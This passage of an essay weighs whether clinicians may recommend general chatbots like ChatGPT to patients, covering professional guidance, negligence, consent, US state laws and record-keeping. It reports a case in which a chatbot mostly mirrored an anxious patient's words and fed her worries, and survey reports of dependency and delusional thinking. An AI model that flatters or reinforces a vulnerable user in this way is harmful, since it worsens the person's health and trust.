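The American Psychological Association has given more detailed advice than the American Psychiatric Association. In its *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), an expert panel advises people not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy, but accepts that they may be a "supportive adjunct" for someone already seeing a professional. For example, a patient with social anxiety could practise introducing himself to a chatbot, as long as he then tries it with people. The panel wants clinicians to ask about chatbot use,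 agree limits with the patient, and read the research behind any app they recommend.

The panel's advice weighs against suggesting ChatGPT for support to the man with low mood, because he has no therapy for it to supplement. The panel also noted that the studies with promising results had tested products made for mental health. The small ChatGPT trial by Kuta and colleagues has appeared since, but its one positive result is too weak to change the panel's advice.

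In June 2026 the association followed up with a guide for patients. The uses it accepts include organising thoughts, exploring coping strategies and preparing for appointments, according to eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health*.

The American Psychiatric Association has been less specific. In a 2023 advisory, *The Basics of Augmented Intelligence*, its staff urged clinicians to be especially cautious about "recommending AI-driven technologies as treatments". The advisory is not an official position (*APA Urges Caution About Incorporating AI Into Clinical Practice*). Brooke Trainum, who directs the association's practice policy, told the FDA's advisers in November 2025 that no high-quality evidence shows current generative models to be effective in mental health care. She also said doctors have a role in discussing how patients can use these tools safely,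 including outside treatment (Craven, 2025, *Medical groups make recommendations for FDA regulation of genAI mental health devices*). Her remarks support discussing ChatGPT with patients but don't settle whether clinicians should suggest it.

Members of the American Psychiatric Association seem to want firmer rules on AI. In the association's *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026), a survey of more than 2,000 psychiatrists, 77% supported FDA clearance for AI therapy apps, and 80% were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack training in AI.

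The American Medical Association has mostly addressed lawmakers and regulators. In April 2026 it asked Congress to prohibit chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions, with FDA review for any that do so, and argued that a disclaimer should not be enough to avoid review (Medical Economics, *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots*, 2026). In October it proposed to the FDA that oversight of generative AI devices should depend on risk. Neither proposal addresses whether a physician may suggest a general-purpose chatbot to patients.

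The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, requires them in its core guidance, *Good medical practice*, to base the treatment they propose on the best available evidence. The guidance does not mention chatbots, but in 2025 NHS England's national mental health director, Claire Murdoch, warned people not to rely on general chatbots for mental health support.

| Body | Preparing for a visit | Emotional support | Treatment |
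|---|---|---|---|
| American Psychological Association | Permits | Permits only alongside professional care | Discourages |
| American Psychiatric Association | Silent | Silent, though it wants doctors to discuss safe use | Urges special caution, in a staff advisory |
| American Medical Association | Silent | Silent | Wants Congress to stop chatbots treating mental illness |
| General Medical Council | Silent | Silent | Silent on chatbots, but requires good evidence for any treatment |
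| NHS England | Silent | Discourages | Discourages |

### Negligence and the standard of care

No court seems to have ruled on whether a clinician is liable for recommending a general-purpose chatbot. The families and states suing over ChatGPT have sued its maker. Lawyers must therefore rely on ordinary negligence law, under which the patient must show that the clinician fell below the standard of care and that this caused harm. The standard is roughly what a reasonably careful clinician with the same training would have done.

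Suppose the doctor tells the man to ask ChatGPT if anything new comes up. His ankles swell, ChatGPT tells him that amlodipine often causes this, and three weeks later he is in hospital with heart failure. His lawyer would argue that a careful doctor would have told him to phone the practice about new symptoms. Since Mount Sinai has published its test of ChatGPT's health section, the doctor could hardly argue that nobody knew ChatGPT might miss an emergency. If she had suggested ChatGPT only for preparing questions, and told him to phone about swelling or breathlessness, the lawyer would have a much weaker case.

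The man would also have to prove that he would probably have avoided the harm if she had advised him properly. He was pasting his blood results into ChatGPT before she said anything, so her lawyer could argue that he would have asked it about his ankles anyway. She could not easily use that defence if she had introduced ChatGPT to someone who had never tried it.

Professional guidance does not bind a court, but expert witnesses can cite it. The psychologists' advisory would probably count against a psychologist who suggested ChatGPT in place of therapy. Guidance could also count against clinicians who never raise the subject of chatbots. According to KUOW's *A new paper says mental health therapists should talk to patients*, a paper in JAMA Psychiatry argues that mental health professionals should routinely ask clients about their AI use. If most of them start asking, a therapist who does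 not may fall below the standard of care.

### Why a label matters

Under the learned intermediary rule, which most US states follow, the maker of a prescription drug or device meets its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, who is supposed to pass the warning on. Otsuka's label for Rejoyn gives its intended use and warnings. If a doctor follows the label but it omits a danger Otsuka knew about, the patient's claim is mainly against Otsuka.

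ChatGPT has no such label, only terms of use, in which OpenAI tells customers not to substitute it for professional advice. OpenAI's lawyers could cite those terms against the patient, and the patient's lawyers could cite them against a doctor who recommended ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice.

Doctors can lawfully prescribe a drug for a use its label does not mention, and they often do, but this practice does little to justify recommending ChatGPT for depression. A doctor who prescribes a drug off-label knows the dose and the common side effects, and can usually cite trials in the new condition, whereas for ChatGPT she would have one small trial and no recommended dose.

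A closer comparison is referral to another professional. A doctor who takes reasonable care in referring a patient to a psychologist is not usually responsible for the psychologist's mistakes, because the psychologist has a licence and her own duty to the patient. ChatGPT has neither, so a court might leave more of the responsibility with the doctor. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues, 2026) warns that clinicians who use AI recommendations in their own decisions without supervision may be guilty of "negligent delegation". The same reasoning could apply to a doctor who relies on a chatbot to watch a depressed patient between visits.

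### Informed consent

A doctor who recommends a chatbot as treatment must follow the ordinary rules of consent and explain the likely benefit, the risks and the alternatives, including doing nothing. In the UK, the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Montgomery* requires doctors to disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant. A doctor does not need formal consent to suggest a chatbot for writing a list.

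For the man with low mood, those risks would include a missed crisis and loss of privacy over what he types. The alternatives would include talking therapy, an antidepressant and coming back in two weeks. The doctor would also have to tell him that the evidence of benefit is thin. Many patients would then decide against the chatbot, which is a reason to have the conversation.

Nadkarni and colleagues point out that patients can't easily give informed consent when companies disclose so little about how they use data. A doctor can only pass on what she knows, so she should also tell the patient which information has not been published.

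### What insurers and lawyers advise

Malpractice insurers and health lawyers have written mostly about AI that clinicians use themselves, such as software that drafts notes. They usually advise keeping a person in charge of the decision, telling the patient and keeping a record. This advice applies fairly well to recommending a chatbot.

Clinicians should also check their insurance. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies from January 2026. Malpractice cover is separate and may have no such exclusion, but a clinic that links to a chatbot on its website could find that its general policy doesn't cover a resulting claim. An email asking the insurer whether its policy covers advice about consumer chatbots would settle this.

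### Should developers answer for harm instead?

Vaidya reported that provider groups pressed the FDA in October 2026 to make developers, rather than doctors, responsible for generative AI devices. On 29 October, the AMA published a framework for dividing responsibility when clinical AI fails (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). In 2025, the AMA had told the federal government it wanted limits on physicians' liability for AI errors.

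These groups represent the doctors who would otherwise be sued, but their argument is sound within its limits. Only the developer can test the model thoroughly or fix it, and a doctor cannot detect a fault that appears once in several hundred conversations. If courts held doctors responsible for such faults, developers would have less reason to find them.

However, a doctor knows things about her patient that a developer does not. OpenAI can't know that the man's father died of heart failure unless somebody tells ChatGPT, and she chose to recommend it to him. She should be responsible for choosing the patient and the task, even if the developer is responsible for the quality of the answers.

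The provider groups' requests to the FDA also concerned medical devices. As long as ChatGPT is not one, a doctor who recommends it would gain nothing even if the FDA granted every request. Nadkarni and colleagues hold clinicians responsible for care decisions, health systems for deploying and monitoring AI, and developers for testing it. When a patient uses a free account at home, no health system does that monitoring.

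### State laws on AI therapy

Illinois passed the best-known law of this kind, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in August 2025. It allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public. They may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, and for some supporting tasks if they remain responsible for them. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

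The Act does not mention therapists who suggest a general assistant to clients. A therapist who tells a client to talk through his depression with ChatGPT every evening comes close to letting AI communicate therapeutically with him. She is probably safe if she suggests it for listing topics to raise at the next session. The Act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, and a lawyer could argue that this covers ChatGPT, but a therapist who relied on that argument would risk becoming the test case.

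The Act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians. In Illinois, the man's doctor could therefore suggest something that a counsellor could be fined for suggesting. This legal difference is not evidence that either would give better advice.

Nevada also restricts mental health providers from using AI to provide care directly to patients, while allowing administrative uses. Utah lets companies offer mental health chatbots if they disclose that the user is talking to AI and follow rules on data and advertising. None of the three states forbids patients from using ChatGPT. Licensing rules usually depend on where the patient is, so a therapist who works by video should check the law in the patient's state as well as in her own.

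### The case for guiding patients

The best argument for guidance is that patients use chatbots whatever their clinicians think. In a 2026 survey by the psychologists' association, 77% of respondents had patients who use AI, and 35% had patients who use it as an extra therapist (Scientific American, *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*). Only 6.3% of invited psychologists responded, according to epocrates, and those who had seen patients use AI were probably more likely to answer. But Pew and KFF also found widespread use when they surveyed patients directly.

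Clinicians can guide patients by reviewing their chatbot conversations with them. Jordan Dale, the Houston Methodist physician, asks to do this when a patient arrives with a diagnosis from a chatbot, Benton reports. He has found patients who forgot to list all their medicines. He also asks about details the chatbot may not have had, such as whether a certain movement relieves the pain. Participants in the Oxford experiment left out details too. Pointing out missing details may help patients ask better questions next time, though no trial has tested this.

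Dale's enthusiasm is unsurprising, since he is his hospital's chief health AI officer, but he advises patients not to rely on these tools alone when delaying care would be risky.

His approach takes time, and it also creates a responsibility. A doctor who has read a conversation in which the patient mentions suicide would have to act on it, and a court would expect her to. That is a good reason to look at the conversation during the appointment rather than invite patients to send in transcripts that nobody will read for a week.

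Clinicians can give patients guidance on using a chatbot without approving of its use. Syracuse University's *Safer Use of AI in Mental Health* advises against using AI for emotional support or medication advice, then offers tips for reducing the harm. Clinicians do the same when they advise smokers who won't quit to avoid smoking in bed.

### The case against endorsement

The opposing argument is that a clinician's endorsement gives a chatbot more credibility than the evidence supports. Patients assume that a doctor has checked what she recommends. This is largely true of drugs, because the FDA has reviewed them and she knows how they work. If she recommends ChatGPT after trying it a few times, patients will trust it almost as much, despite far less evidence.

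Nadkarni and colleagues describe a case that supports this concern. Ms A, a 27-year-old paralegal with an anxiety disorder, was looking for a therapist and began talking to a chatbot that a friend had recommended. These were her scores, on which higher numbers mean worse symptoms:

| | Anxiety (0 to 21) | Depression (0 to 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Around the time she began | 16 | 14 |
| Six months later | 8 | 6 |
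| Nine months later | 18 | 14 |

At six months, Ms A's doctor could easily have concluded that the chatbot worked and recommended it to the next patient. Over the following months, Ms A noticed that the chatbot mostly mirrored her words and sometimes fed her worries. She felt more isolated from the colleagues she used to confide in. She eventually agreed to a higher dose of her medication and began looking seriously for a therapist.

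One case cannot show that the chatbot caused the relapse, since her job had also become more stressful. She might also have improved without the chatbot. The case does show how little a doctor can learn from one good follow-up visit. Kirk and colleagues' trial, which found no discernible benefit to mental health, is better evidence.

In the psychologists' survey, more than a third of those whose patients used AI for therapy or companionship reported some dependency in these patients, and 15% reported delusional thinking associated with the AI use. These are percentages of psychologists, not patients, so they do not show how common the problems are.

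Both sides accept that clinicians should ask patients about chatbots and warn them of the dangers. They disagree about whether to recommend one to a patient who does not already use one and has few other options. Supporters of guidance would say that an imperfect assistant is better than nothing. That is plausible for someone who can't understand a leaflet, but the larger trials provide little evidence that it is true for nightly emotional support.

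### Books, websites and exercise apps

Clinicians often recommend untested resources, such as a book on sleep, a charity's website or a step-counting app, and are not expected to cite a randomised trial for them. It would be inconsistent to demand one before they mention that ChatGPT can put a leaflet into plainer words.

A doctor who recommends a self-help book can read all of it first, and every patient gets the same text. In England's Reading Well scheme, health professionals choose the self-help books that public libraries lend. Nobody could vet a general-purpose chatbot's answers in this way. A step counter can also be wrong, but an error of 500 steps will not persuade a patient to stop taking a medicine, as a chatbot's wrong answer could.

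Online programmes that do well in early trials can still add little to usual care. In the REEACT trial, British researchers randomly assigned 691 patients with depression to usual care from their GP, either alone or with one of two online programmes of cognitive behavioural therapy, one of which, MoodGYM, was free to anyone. Four months later, about half of the patients offered a programme were still depressed, compared with 44% of those who had usual care alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most patients offered a programme had completed only one or two sessions. Earlier trials of such programmes had looked promising, so the doctors who recommended them were not careless, but the REEACT result is a reason to expect less from ChatGPT than its popularity suggests.

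A sensible rule for informal suggestions is that the doctor should know roughly what the patient will get, and a mistake should do little harm. Suggesting a chatbot to help a patient prepare for an appointment meets this rule, but suggesting one to help him decide whether to stop a drug fails both parts of it.

### Conflicts of interest

A doctor who owns shares in an AI company, or is paid to advise one, should tell patients before recommending its product. This is an ordinary duty, but patients will find these ties harder to check than ties to drug makers. In the United States, the federal Open Payments database lists what makers of drugs and medical devices pay doctors. OpenAI does not have to report such payments as long as ChatGPT is not classified as a medical device, even though the company has worked with hundreds of physicians on its health tests.

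Smaller influences, such as familiarity with a product, can also affect a recommendation. In April 2026 OpenAI announced a free version of ChatGPT for verified US clinicians, according to Medical Economics. Drug companies have long given doctors free samples in the hope that familiarity will lead to prescriptions. A doctor who uses ChatGPT every day for work may suggest the same brand to patients, although the patients' version is a different product. She could reduce this influence by saying what task a chatbot might help with and letting the patient choose which one to use, unless she has evidence that one is better.

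Hospitals can have interests of their own, for instance when they buy a company's software or develop a product with the company. Professional bodies can too, because psychologists and psychiatrists could lose work to chatbots. Even so, the evidence so far mostly supports these bodies' warnings against chatbots.

### What to tell the patient and what to record

The conversation can take two or three minutes. The doctor should ask what the patient already uses a chatbot for, name the task she is suggesting it for, and say what the patient should still bring to the practice. She should explain that the chatbot can sound certain when it is wrong, and that the practice cannot see the conversations. A patient with low mood also needs the number of a crisis line and a date for the next appointment.

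Clinicians should give some patients a firmer answer. *How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* lists active suicidal thoughts, psychosis and severe substance use as situations where a chatbot is no substitute for professional care. The psychologists' panel adds a less obvious group, people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may repeatedly ask a chatbot for reassurance and feel worse as a result.

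The guide advises clinicians to record the risks they discussed and the intended scope of use. For the man with high blood pressure, a note might read:

> Already uses ChatGPT (free version) to interpret blood results. Suggested using it only to prepare questions for next visit. Advised not to start, stop or change tablets based on its answers. Asked him to phone us about ankle swelling, breathlessness or worsening mood, and to call an ambulance for chest pain, regardless of the chatbot's answers. Discussed privacy and leaving out identifying details. Not recommended as treatment for low mood; mood assessed today, review in two weeks. No financial interest in the product.

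The note would help the doctor if the patient later sued. More immediately, the next clinician to see him will know what he was told and can ask whether he is still using ChatGPT only for his questions.
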